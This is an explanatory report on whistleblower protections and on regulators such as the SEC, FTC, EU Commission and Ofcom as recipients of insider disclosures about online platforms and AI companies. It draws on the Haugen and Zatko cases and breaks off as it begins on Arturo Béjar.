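# Regulators as recipients of insider disclosures about online platforms and AI companies

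## What an insider needs from the body that receives a report

Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing that one knows of through one's work. The person who reports it, the insider, may be a current or former employee or a contractor. The insider makes a disclosure by passing the information to a recipient who might act on it, such as a manager, a government office or a newspaper.

Most laws on insider disclosures were developed to address fraud, unsafe workplaces and dangerous products, and they fit online platforms and AI companies badly. When employees of social media companies believed that their companies' products were harming people, no US regulator was responsible for platform safety, so they took their evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (the federal agency that polices what companies tell investors), legislators and the press. People inside AI companies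 now have more specific places to go: the European Union's AI Office, state authorities in California and New York, and possibly the government institutes that test advanced models. How much any of these recipients can help an insider depends heavily on what it is able and allowed to do.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, supports the case for insider reports with evidence from other industries, where whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. The figure applies only loosely to AI, since fraud is illegal and investigators know what it looks like. The guide's other argument, which fits AI better, is that employees are far more likely than a regulator to notice a danger, because the technology moves fast and few people outside the companies understand it.

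### How a report travels

Reporting follows much the same sequence everywhere. An insider sees something, decides it is worth the risk of reporting, and picks a recipient. The recipient works out whether the report is credible and within its remit, looks for more evidence, and then acts or closes the file.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which sets minimum standards for whistleblower law in the member states, gives national authorities deadlines for responding to reports. An authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months, or six in justified cases, it must tell the insider what it has done or plans to do, and why. An authority that lacks competence over the matter must pass the report to one that has it. The directive calls the response to a report "follow-up", which can range from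 an internal enquiry to prosecution and can also mean closing the procedure. An authority can meet every deadline and investigate diligently without reducing the danger the insider reported.

According to the preamble to the European Union's whistleblower directive, lack of confidence that reporting will work is one of the main things that keep people silent. Ganz and Koch call it the primary deterrent.

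### Employer, authority, public

An internal report goes to a manager, a compliance office or the board. An external report goes to a public authority. Public disclosure makes the information available to anyone, usually through the press or social media. The law tends to protect internal reports most readily and public disclosure least.

British law shows the ladder clearly. Under *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (1998), a chapter of the UK's employment legislation, a worker who tells the employer needs only a reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed wrongs. A worker who tells a regulator on the official list must also reasonably believe that the matter belongs to that regulator and that the allegation is substantially true. Going to a journalist brings further conditions. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, going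 to the journalist must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and one of three things must hold:

- the worker reasonably expects punishment for reporting to the employer or the regulator;
- no listed regulator covers the matter, and the worker reasonably expects the employer to hide or destroy the evidence;
- the worker has already reported the matter to the employer or the regulator.

The law drops that last set of alternatives for exceptionally serious failures. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, Swiss courts apply a similar sequence, in which an insider reports first to the employer, then to the authority, and goes public only as a last resort.

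One reason for the order is that the people closest to a problem can often fix it fastest, which is why the EU directive encourages internal reports. Another is loyalty. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) that employees owe their employer loyalty and discretion, and that an internal report is in principle the best way to reconcile those duties with the public interest. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* raises a further worry about AI, that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it.

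The order of reporting has exceptions that matter for AI. The EU directive lets an insider go straight to an authority with the same protection as for an internal report. It also protects public disclosure where the authorities have failed to act in time, where there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or where an external report would bring retaliation or has little prospect of working. *Halet* concerned an employee of the accounting firm PwC who gave a journalist 16 documents, most of them tax returns. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Victory for whistleblowers*, the court found going to the media acceptable because the conduct was part of the employer's normal activities and was not illegal. An internal report achieves little when management already knows about the conduct and considers it normal business. Much the same is true when a company has weighed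 a model's risks and chosen to release it.

American law gives less protection to insiders who go public. Ganz and Koch say that protecting public disclosure would be unprecedented in the US and advise legislators against attempting it. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret to report a suspected violation of law, but only if they reveal it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An American insider with technical evidence therefore depends heavily on finding the right public authority.

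### Whom and what the law covers

A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the insider for making it. Such punishment, called retaliation, includes dismissal, demotion and legal threats. The European Union's whistleblower directive also lists bad references, withheld training, industry-wide blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. Because employers rarely admit the motive, the directive shifts the burden of proof to them. Once insiders show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its action.

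A whistleblower law's personal scope is the set of people it protects. The EU directive covers contractors, shareholders, volunteers, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the insider's report. California's general whistleblower statute covers only employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as a serious gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

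Material scope is the set of subjects on which the law protects a disclosure. The EU directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, public health and data protection. The British list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. To be protected, an insider must be someone the law covers, report on a subject it covers, and use a channel it recognises. A contractor with proof of a crime can therefore go unprotected because of their employment status, as can an employee whose evidence shows a danger that breaks no law.

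Many technology companies have employees sign broad nondisclosure agreements. In the US, such an agreement may deter a report even where a court would probably refuse to enforce it. British law voids any such clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, and the EU whistleblower directive does not let employees waive their rights under it.

### Anonymous and confidential reports

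Protection against retaliation works after the retaliation has happened, often through a lawsuit. Keeping the insider's identity secret can prevent retaliation, because an employer cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify.

An insider can report anonymously, without the recipient knowing who they are, or confidentially, with the recipient knowing their name but being required to keep it secret. Anonymous insiders don't have to trust the recipient's discretion, but they are difficult to question further unless the channel allows messages in both directions. Confidential reporting makes conversation easy, but the insider depends on the officials who know the name to keep it secret. The EU directive requires every authority that receives reports to keep the insider's identity confidential, except when the law makes disclosure necessary in an investigation or court proceedings. Each member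 state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. The directive still protects insiders who report anonymously and are later identified.

Leaving out an insider's name may not conceal who they are. If only four people had access to a test result, a report that quotes it narrows the search to those four. The directive therefore extends the duty of confidentiality to any information from which someone could deduce the insider's identity. The Institute for Law & AI sees the same danger in company hotlines, because it is easier to guess who used one when fewer people are allowed to.

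### Four questions about a recipient

An insider choosing a body to report to needs to know whether the law forbids the employer to retaliate for a report to that body, and whether the insider's identity will stay secret. The insider also needs to know whether the people who read the report have the expertise to understand it, and whether the body can act on what it learns by demanding documents, ordering a change or imposing a penalty.

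Whistleblower statutes deal mostly with the first question and partly with the second. Ganz and Koch add requirements for the agency itself, including ready access to technical AI expertise, and insist that an agency with the power to act matters as much as protecting the insider. Under the preamble to the EU directive, authorities that receive reports similarly need the capacity and powers to assess an allegation and to address the breach, or at least the power to refer it to a body that can. A competent regulator is a public body with both legal authority over the conduct and the expertise to judge the report. No such body has existed for much of what platforms and AI companies do.

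Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that her employer skipped a safety test. The company's published policy promises to check before every release whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. The new model is on sale, and she can find no record of the check. She writes to a state agency. State law forbids the company from punishing people who report serious dangers to that agency. Only two officials learn her name, and they keep it confidential. The agency's technical staff read the logs she sends, ask sensible questions and conclude that she is probably right. But its lawyers find that no statute requires the test. The agency cannot demand the company's records, order the test or halt sales, so it closes the file.

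She had three of the four things she needed, but the model stayed on sale. If a statute had obliged companies to follow the safety policies they publish, the same logs would have been evidence of a violation. The Institute for Law & AI finds the same problem in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, under which the state attorney general may receive reports of catastrophic risk but has no clear mandate to intervene when no one has broken the law.

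### Reporting a violation and reporting a danger

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in the US. Congress has instead legislated industry by industry. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, lists protections for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. State laws fill some of the gaps. Most of these protections apply to reports of lawbreaking. California's general statute is strong for a law of this kind. It covers reports of any violation of federal, state or local law, whether the employee goes to the government or to someone with authority inside the company.

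Many worries about AI don't involve any broken rule. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose tests show that its model will give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, if they put a little effort into getting around the safeguards. The company releases the model anyway. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect an employee who warned the government unless the release broke some rule.

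Some laws protect reports of danger instead. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on an early version of California's main study of AI policy, lists several. The federal law for government employees protects a disclosure that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois law uses similar words and also covers private-sector workers, and railway workers are protected when they report a hazardous condition in good faith. Under any of these laws, an engineer can use her training to judge how bad a danger is and how likely, without first becoming an expert on statutes.

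If the law protects only reports of substantial danger, an insider may not know whether a court will agree that a danger qualified, because novel risks are hard to estimate. But companies fairly object that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a competitor obtain trade secrets by hiring someone who knew them. The Institute for Law & AI proposes broad protection for reports of danger, limited if necessary to those made to a designated government office that can keep secrets.

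The EU directive falls between the two approaches. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that appears lawful but defeats the purpose of the law. This helps against clever evasion, but only where there is a law whose purpose the conduct defeats.

Company safety policies seem to offer another middle way, since the hypothetical engineer could at least show that her employer broke its own promise. Bullock and Arnold warn against protecting insiders only when a company violates its own policy, because a company could then reduce its exposure by promising less. CITP wants a proposed federal bill on AI whistleblowers to cover failures to follow internal safety protocols. The two positions are compatible if a broken policy is an additional ground for protection, alongside danger. The insider would then have something definite to point to, and a company that weakened its promises would still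 face reports of the danger itself.

### The California Report's design choices

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published in response in June 2025 and does not endorse any bill. Its chapter on whistleblowers uses the federal statute for government employees as a template and sets out the choices lawmakers have to make when writing a law for AI companies.

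The paper first discusses personal scope, where it is unsettled whether a law should cover contractors and other third parties. According to the paper, wider coverage would improve accountability, but developers might have to build extra reporting channels and legal frameworks for people they do not employ. On material scope, the paper notes that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy can be plainly risky without being illegal, and it suggests that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk, as in cybersecurity. A law must also specify who may receive a report, such as the company's board or a designated government body, and the procedure for reporting, with secure and perhaps anonymous channels. Finally, legislators should check what existing law covers. Public-sector employees generally have stronger protections, but private companies build most of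 the models. Some public-sector rules may still reach a company's staff when the government buys its AI.

These choices bear mainly on protection and secrecy. The chapter leaves out enforcement mechanisms and nondisclosure agreements by design, and it has little on what a government recipient should be able to do with a report. Commenting on the draft, Bullock and Arnold argued that how the state handles the information may matter even more than protecting the person who brings it, since by default there would be no clear chain of command for processing a report and getting it to decision-makers. They proposed a secure government hotline or office with set procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on disclosures. The final version calls for clarity about the reporting process but does not recommend such an office.

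The draft drew more than 60 responses. Several respondents questioned whether California's government had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all. Bommasani and colleagues listed those doubts among the topics outside their scope.

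## Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko: platform safety taken to a securities regulator

Frances Haugen joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019 and worked first on civic misinformation, then on counter-espionage. She gave up on reform from within after the 2020 election, when the company broke up Civic Integrity, the team that had tried to keep the platform safe during the vote. Before leaving in May 2021, she secretly copied internal documents, tens of thousands of them according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. They included surveys of teenagers, experiments on how the site ranks posts, and notes from briefings with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

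Much of the research Haugen disclosed was other people's work. At her Senate hearing (printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online*, 2023), she said that she had never worked directly on teenagers' mental health and that anyone in the company could read the research on it. Such wide access probably helped her stay anonymous, since many employees could have been the source of the documents.

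### From the newspaper to the Senate

The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on the documents in September 2021. According to Gizmodo, the series covered research on Instagram's psychological effects on young women, reports of human trafficking, and a programme called XCheck that exempted some prominent users from the rules. Haugen's lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on behalf of an anonymous client.

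On 30 September Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, told a Senate subcommittee that the research was "not a bombshell". Haugen gave up her anonymity three days later on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and on 5 October she testified to the same subcommittee. She asked Congress to give outside researchers access to the company's data and to amend Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, so that it no longer covers platforms' own decisions about ranking. She also called for a dedicated federal regulator where people who had worked inside the platforms could spend part of their careers.

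Haugen's case for a new regulator was mostly about expertise. She told the senators that the only people trained to read Facebook's experiments had learned to do it at Facebook or a similar company. In her prepared text, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), she compared the existing regulators to a transport department that could only watch cars drive down the highway and had never crash-tested one.

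Haugen testified to British lawmakers on 25 October and to the European Parliament on 8 November. She made the same charges to a US House subcommittee on 1 December (Haugen 2021, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*).

Facebook executives said that Haugen was not an expert in the subjects she discussed and that millions of other documents could counter hers, according to Kang's (2021) New York Times article, *Facebook Faces a Public Relations Crisis. What About a Legal One?* The objection about her expertise has some merit, because Haugen told senators several times that a question lay outside her own work. That objection matters less for the documents, which recorded what Facebook's researchers had told their colleagues.

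### How harm to users becomes a securities complaint

The SEC can act when a publicly traded company misleads investors, but it has no authority over whether an app is good for teenagers. Haugen's lawyers therefore had to argue that Facebook had made false or incomplete statements to investors about each harm.

The complaint about teenagers, for example, began with internal research in which 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse and 17% said it made eating problems worse. The lawyers then cited a public statement that seemed to conflict with this research: Zuckerberg had told Congress in March 2021 that he did not believe the platform harmed children. They also had to explain why an investor would care. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists the three reasons they gave. Parents and teenagers who knew the truth might leave,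 which would reduce advertising revenue. Some investors would refuse on ethical grounds to own the shares, and others would stay away because they expected tougher regulation.

Lawyers call a fact "material" if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A misleading statement about an immaterial fact does not break securities law, even if it looks bad.

The other seven complaints follow the same pattern. Just Security and CBS News describe these contrasts:

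| Subject | What Facebook told the public or investors | What the internal documents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Zuckerberg did not believe the platform harmed children | Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls |
| 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol | It removed content that incited violence | It acted on as little as 1% of violent speech |
| Ethnic violence | It was taking the right corrective action after Myanmar | It had no software to detect hateful posts in Hindi or Bengali |
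| Prominent users | The same rules applied to everyone | XCheck shielded many accounts from enforcement |
| Ranking of posts | A 2018 change put friends and family first | The change made outrage and misinformation spread more easily |
| Human trafficking | It did not tell investors about the problem | Traffickers used its platforms to recruit and exploit people |
| Number of users | 5% to 10% of accounts were duplicates | Its advertising figures ignored duplicates and overstated how many people saw an advert |
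| Hate speech | It removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified | It removed as little as 3% to 5% of all hate speech |

Some of the contrasts between the Facebook executives' figures and the researchers' figures are weaker than they look. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40 of them, 38 of which its software found before anyone complained. The company can truthfully report that its software found 95% of the removed messages before any user reported them, even though 96% of the hateful messages stay up. Just Security warned that the two sets of figures were hard to compare for reasons like this. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, cited a third measure, the prevalence of hate speech on the platform, which he said was 0.05% and had fallen by about half in three quarters. A regulator would have to show that the public number misled investors,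 which is harder than showing that another number was worse.

In response to the survey of teenagers, an Instagram spokesperson said that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Neither figure establishes what Instagram caused, because both rest on what girls reported about themselves. The securities complaint needed proof that Facebook had the finding and misled investors about it, not proof of causation.

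The SEC would also have to prove what executives intended. Donald Langevoort, a securities law expert at Georgetown, told Kang that the difficult part would be showing that executives had misrepresented facts rather than offered opinion or "puffery" (vague corporate boasting). Zuckerberg's statement that he did not *believe* the platform harmed children is close to pure opinion. To hold him personally responsible, regulators would have to show that he knew the company was hiding information that could sway investors.

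The complaint about inflated user numbers had the least to do with safety, but Howard Fischer, a former SEC trial lawyer, thought it was the strongest. One internal study found more accounts for young American adults than there were young American adults. Another looked at 5,000 new accounts and found that existing users had created between 32% and 56% of them. User numbers clearly matter to investors because they drive advertising revenue, which drives the share price.

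The general approach was plausible. In 2019 Facebook had paid the SEC $100 million to settle accusations that it had not told investors about a data privacy breach. But a company worth nearly $1 trillion could easily afford a penalty of that size.

### What a securities complaint leaves out

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone responded to the complaints by saying that the company's SEC filings already made extensive disclosures about user engagement, duplicate accounts and the difficulty of keeping the platform safe. Whether or not that was accurate, it would be a reasonable defence in securities law, because a company that frankly tells investors its product harms some children has met its duty to those investors and can go on selling the product.

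Haugen's central complaint to the Senate was about a decision Zuckerberg made on how Facebook ranked posts. The company ranked them partly by a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", which rewarded content that drew comments and reshares. Haugen testified that in April 2020 staff gave Zuckerberg a list of changes that would slow the spread of hate speech and misinformation. One was to stop ranking posts by the reactions they were likely to provoke as people reshared them. She said he declined to make this change, even in countries at risk of violence, if it lowered the overall measure. The SEC could punish Facebook for misleading investors about that choice, but it has no general power to order a different ranking system.

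Under the materiality test, harm is also measured by its effect on the company's value. Haugen said that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of the six languages of Ethiopia, where she believed the platform was fanning ethnic violence. She also recalled that about 87% of spending against misinformation went to English, the language of roughly 9% of users. If Facebook earned little in a country, even a deadly failure there might barely affect its revenue. The deaths themselves would not count toward materiality, though the lawyers could still argue that the failure hurt the company's reputation or brought regulation closer, as they did in the complaint about ethnic violence.

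Much of the useful material in the documents had no place in the complaints. Harvard's Shorenstein Center counted 70 distinct recommendations in the studies that accompanied the SEC report. The studies also included a detailed account of Project Daisy, an attempt to reduce teenagers' anxiety by hiding the number of likes on a post. A safety regulator would want to know which of the recommendations the company had tried and what happened, whereas the SEC would need them mainly as evidence of what executives knew.

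### The SEC's rules for insiders

The SEC was attractive despite the awkward fit because it offered whistleblowers legal protection. Congress created the agency's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. Kang reports that Haugen's lawyers chose the SEC because of that programme, though Haugen said she had also come to see it as the agency with the clearest path to reining in Facebook.

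Any individual can file, whether or not they work for the company, but an organisation cannot. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the information must concern a possible violation of federal securities law, and the person must give it voluntarily, in writing and directly to the SEC, even if they have already told a newspaper or another agency. An award also requires original information, meaning information that the SEC did not already have and that comes from the insider's own knowledge or analysis.

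If an insider's information leads to a successful SEC action with sanctions above $1 million, the insider receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. For a penalty the size of Facebook's $100 million SEC settlement in 2019, the award would be $10 million to $30 million. An insider who reports internally first can keep a claim to the award by going to the SEC within 120 days.

An insider may report anonymously, but must do so through a lawyer to qualify for an award. The lawyer keeps a form that the insider has signed under penalty of perjury, and investigators can put further questions through the lawyer. Insiders who give their names get confidentiality, with exceptions for court proceedings and for sharing with other agencies. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections* (2017), people who use the online form must tick a box to say that they are filing under the whistleblower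 programme, or they do not get its extra confidentiality protections.

Dodd-Frank also forbids retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it does not protect employees who report only to their employer and not to the SEC. A separate law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees of public companies who report securities violations internally. Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, said that Dodd-Frank protected her from lawsuits. His claim was sound for her reports to the SEC but much less certain for the documents she gave to a newspaper.

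The programme is less good at keeping insiders informed about what happens to their reports. SEC staff sort every tip and pass the specific and credible ones to investigators, but the agency generally won't confirm that an investigation exists. When *60 Minutes* and Kang each asked about Haugen's complaints, the SEC declined to say whether it was investigating. The European Union's whistleblower directive, by contrast, requires authorities to report back to whistleblowers within months.

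The programme has also shrunk lately. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm, reports that the SEC awarded about $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, down from $255 million the year before, while the agency's headcount fell by 17%. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards often come years after the tips behind them, so one quarter of denials is weak evidence of how the agency treats new reports. The loss of staff is more worrying for an insider whose evidence takes time to understand.

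Later Meta whistleblowers used the SEC too, and so did OpenAI insiders in 2024.

### Twitter and the order it had already signed

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by Mudge, ran security at Twitter until the company fired him in January 2022. In July he sent a disclosure of about 200 pages to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is responsible for consumer protection. He alleged that Twitter had neglected basic security for a decade and that foreign governments could exploit the gaps.

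The FTC could check these claims against the terms of a 2011 settlement with Twitter over failures to protect users' data. The settlement required Twitter to maintain a comprehensive information security programme for ten years and have an independent auditor assess it every other year, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Zatko testified that Twitter never built the systems it needed to comply, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

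An order like this makes an insider's evidence much easier to use. Without one, the FTC has to show that a company's conduct was unfair or deceptive, and it usually cannot fine the company for a first offence. Once an order is in place, the agency can seek penalties for breaking its terms. If an engineer reports that nobody logs who opens users' data, investigators can compare the report with the order's written requirement to run a security programme, without having to ask whether shareholders would have cared.

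*Questions for the Record* (Zatko, 2022), Zatko's written answers to the Senate, describes a company that generally could not tell whether an employee had looked at user data improperly, because it kept too few logs and monitored them too little. Zatko wrote that Twitter also could not reliably delete a user's data on request, because it did not know where all its data was stored. When the French privacy regulator questioned Twitter's use of cookies, the small files that track visitors to a website, he wrote that the company's engineers could not trace them through its systems, so they changed the cookies and waited to see what broke.

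According to CNN (2022), Twitter called Zatko's disclosure "a false narrative" full of inconsistencies and inaccuracies, and said its timing seemed designed to harm the company. CNN's original report, carried by KTVZ, also included the counterclaim that Zatko at times did not understand what the FTC order required. After he testified, a company spokesperson again said the allegations were inaccurate but did not identify which ones.

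The FTC had acted on the order before Zatko wrote to it. The Record's *Twitter whistleblower testifies to Congress, calls for tech regulation reforms* notes that in May 2022 Twitter settled a complaint that it had violated the 2011 order. Twitter paid $150 million for targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for security. Zatko's disclosure came two months later, so it cannot have caused that penalty, but the case shows that the order was enforceable.

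If Zatko was right, his case also shows how little an enforceable order can achieve, because Twitter still lacked basic safeguards after more than a decade of regular audits under the 2011 order. He told senators that the FTC was "a little over their head" against companies of this size, according to TAG24's *Twitter whistleblower spills on foreign agents and lack of data safeguards*. He said Twitter was more afraid of the French regulator. He wrote that executives and investors could treat a one-time fine as an exception that left future revenue untouched, but they paid attention to continuing costs, such as fines set as a percentage of revenue or a ban from a market until the company fixed the problem. He also recommended audits by firms that Twitter did not hire or pay.

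The FTC had no whistleblower programme like the SEC's. Zatko supported a bill, the FTC Whistleblower Act of 2021, that would have banned retaliation for reports to the company or the government, kept insiders' identities secret and paid awards, but it expired when that Congress ended. An insider with evidence that a company had broken an FTC order therefore had reason to report to the SEC as well, to gain whistleblower protection, and to find a way to describe the breach as a fraud on investors. This protection did not apply to Zatko's dismissal, because Dodd-Frank covers retaliation that comes after a report to the SEC, and he lost his job six months before he sent his disclosure.

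Both insiders' complaints leaked to the press through Congress. CBS News got Haugen's SEC letters from a congressional source, and CNN got Zatko's disclosure from a Democratic aide. Haugen had chosen to go public anyway. An insider who wants to remain unknown takes a risk by also sending the papers to a congressional committee, which lacks the SEC's strict confidentiality rules.

Congress, unlike a newspaper, can compel testimony. Zatko appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee under subpoena on 13 September 2022 (Hendrix, 2022, *Transcript*). A subpoena lets a witness answer questions that a confidentiality agreement might otherwise discourage them from answering.

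Zatko's allegations had their most immediate use in private litigation, when Elon Musk added them to his court case to get out of an agreement to buy Twitter. Musk still completed the purchase in October 2022. Twitter's shares then stopped trading, which removed most of the SEC's interest in what the company said about its security. The FTC's order still applied, and in 2023 a federal court refused the new owner's request to end it.

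### What came of Haugen's disclosures

The SEC is not known to have brought a case against Facebook over Haugen's complaints. Her lawyers filed two more complaints in February 2022, on misinformation about climate change and covid-19, according to The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen's lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors*. The agency may have investigated without saying so. It may also have agreed with the experts who told Kang that a case would be hard to win.

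Investors sued Meta without waiting for the SEC to act, and any damages would go to shareholders. *Meta Hit with Class Action Over Facebook Stock Price Drops*, a report on ClassAction.org, describes a lawsuit based on the Journal's articles. The plaintiff blamed Haugen's disclosures for falls in the share price on four days in September and October 2021. Another shareholder complaint, available on the court-records service Docket Alarm, cited the company's assurances about children's safety and its count of duplicate accounts. These suits can fairly be called a result of the disclosures, since the plaintiffs relied on documents the public would not otherwise have seen.

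The disclosures are also linked to the state lawsuits, though more loosely. KSL's *Whistleblower says Facebook put profit before reining in hate speech* reports that Tye confirmed some of the documents had gone to the attorneys general of several states, including California, Vermont and Tennessee. All three states sued Meta, as Facebook had renamed itself, in October 2023, but dozens of others sued on the same day, which suggests that early access to the documents did not determine whether a state sued. The states had also spent two years on their own investigation, with legal powers to demand evidence from the company.

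Haugen's influence is easier to see in the states' argument. In its complaint, the D.C. Attorney General's Office (2023) alleged that Meta had known of links between young people's excessive use of social media and depression, anxiety and insomnia, "despite its contrary public statements". Haugen's lawyers had also contrasted Meta's public statements with what it knew privately. But the District of Columbia sued under consumer protection law, which treats users and their parents as the people deceived, so it did not need to show an effect on investors. The court could also consider how the product itself treats children, and the complaint challenged features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. A state attorney general was therefore a better recipient than the SEC for disclosures about the harms Haugen cared most about.

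Many of the remedies US senators proposed at Haugen's hearing predated her disclosures. Edward Markey asked her to endorse a bill on addictive design features. John Thune promoted one on ranking algorithms and had another that would explore a federal programme for technology employees who report wrongdoing. Haugen gave these proposals publicity and some new evidence. She did the same in Europe, where the British government and the European Commission had both published their plans for platform regulation before she went public.

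Haugen had more influence on the Kids Online Safety Act. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the 2021 hearing, introduced it in February 2022, four months after she testified. Their version would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent specified harms to minors, including eating disorders and suicidal behaviour. Haugen had no such rule to rely on. Under it, an internal study of Instagram and eating disorders could itself be evidence of a violation. The two senators had been investigating the company before she came forward, so they might have written a similar bill without her.

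The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by the end of that year, more than four years after the hearing.

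## Later Meta whistleblowers and Europe's new platform regulators

Europe put regulators in charge of platform safety while Congress was still debating. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Britain's Online Safety Act became law that October, and its main duties took effect in stages during 2025. Both laws require companies to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to users, so an insider with evidence of harm no longer has to present it as evidence that the company deceived investors. Yet the best-known Meta whistleblowers since then have mostly gone to Congress, the SEC and the American courts.

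### What the European regulators can demand and punish

The DSA's strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, which the European Commission supervises itself. According to its *Securing the Digital Space*, the Commission can demand information, interview people and inspect a company's premises, and fines can reach 6% of global turnover. It also issues orders to retain data, as its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen (2025), told the European Parliament in *Parliamentary question*. If a breach persists and causes serious and urgent harm, the Commission can ask the regulator in the company's home country to seek a court order temporarily restricting access to the service (European Commission, 2026).

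Suppose a platform tells the Commission in its yearly risk assessment that few teenagers receive unwanted sexual messages, and an employee sends the Commission results from an internal survey in which one in eight teenagers had received one in the past week. The Commission can demand the rest of the survey, ask why the assessment left it out, and fine the company if the assessment was inadequate, without having to work out how the survey would have affected the share price.

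Haugen had complained that no regulator employed people who could read a platform's experiments. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)150* (2025) shows some progress. In 2024 the Commission had the equivalent of about 81 full-time staff supervising some 25 services. Its recruits that year included data scientists, and it paid €7 million for technical help from its own centre for studying algorithms. It sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine formal proceedings. It imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

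In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also demand documents, and on 1 April 2026 it required more than 30 providers to submit over 70 risk assessments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued formal information requests to more than 30 providers* (2026). An insider who knows that one of those assessments omits a bad result could now point Ofcom to the omission.

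### How the regulators take reports from insiders

On 30 April 2024, the Commission opened whistleblower tools for the DSA and for the Digital Markets Act, a companion law on competition. Insiders can use the DSA tool to submit memos, emails, data and internal research in any of the EU's 24 official languages, anonymously if they choose. Its subjects include recommender systems, advertising, elections and children's rights, which cover most of what Haugen disclosed.

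The Commission said people could use the tools "without fear of reprisal", according to MLex's *Digital platforms whistleblower tools rolled out by EU Commission* (2024). Encryption and anonymity reduce the risk of reprisal, but the legal protection is incomplete. The Digital Markets Act amended the EU whistleblower directive to cover reports of breaches of that act, but the DSA made no such amendment. An insider who reports a DSA breach may therefore have to show that it also falls within a field the directive already lists, such as consumer protection or data protection, or rely on a broader national law.

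Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters, has a broader law. The *Protected Disclosures Policy (External)* (2024) of Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media and online safety regulator, explains that a worker can report a failure to comply with almost any legal obligation, as well as a danger to someone's health or safety. Irish law protects much the same people as the EU whistleblower directive and makes it a crime to punish them for reporting. Coimisiún na Meán helps enforce the DSA, but the policy doesn't list the DSA among the subjects on which the regulator may receive disclosures. So the regulator might have to forward a report about a DSA breach to another authority.

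Ofcom joined the official list of recipients for online safety disclosures on 27 December 2023 (Ofcom, *Annual whistleblowing report 2023-24*, 2024). Before then, a worker who reported a platform to Ofcom had to meet British law's stricter conditions for wider disclosures to be protected. The easier test for listed regulators now applies. Employment tribunals enforce the protection, and Ofcom has no say in whether a worker qualifies.

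Ofcom tells insiders in its guidance that it accepts anonymous reports and assigns a case officer to each one. It recommends raising concerns with the employer first where that is reasonable, and warns that it cannot promise anonymity or action. It also tells insiders to report what they already know and not to gather more evidence. This is prudent legal advice, but Haugen would have had far less evidence to disclose if she had followed it.

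### Arturo Béjar and the survey of teenagers

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety tools until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021, after his teenage daughter began receiving unwanted sexual advances there. He helped run a large survey of Instagram users' experiences over the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in that time.

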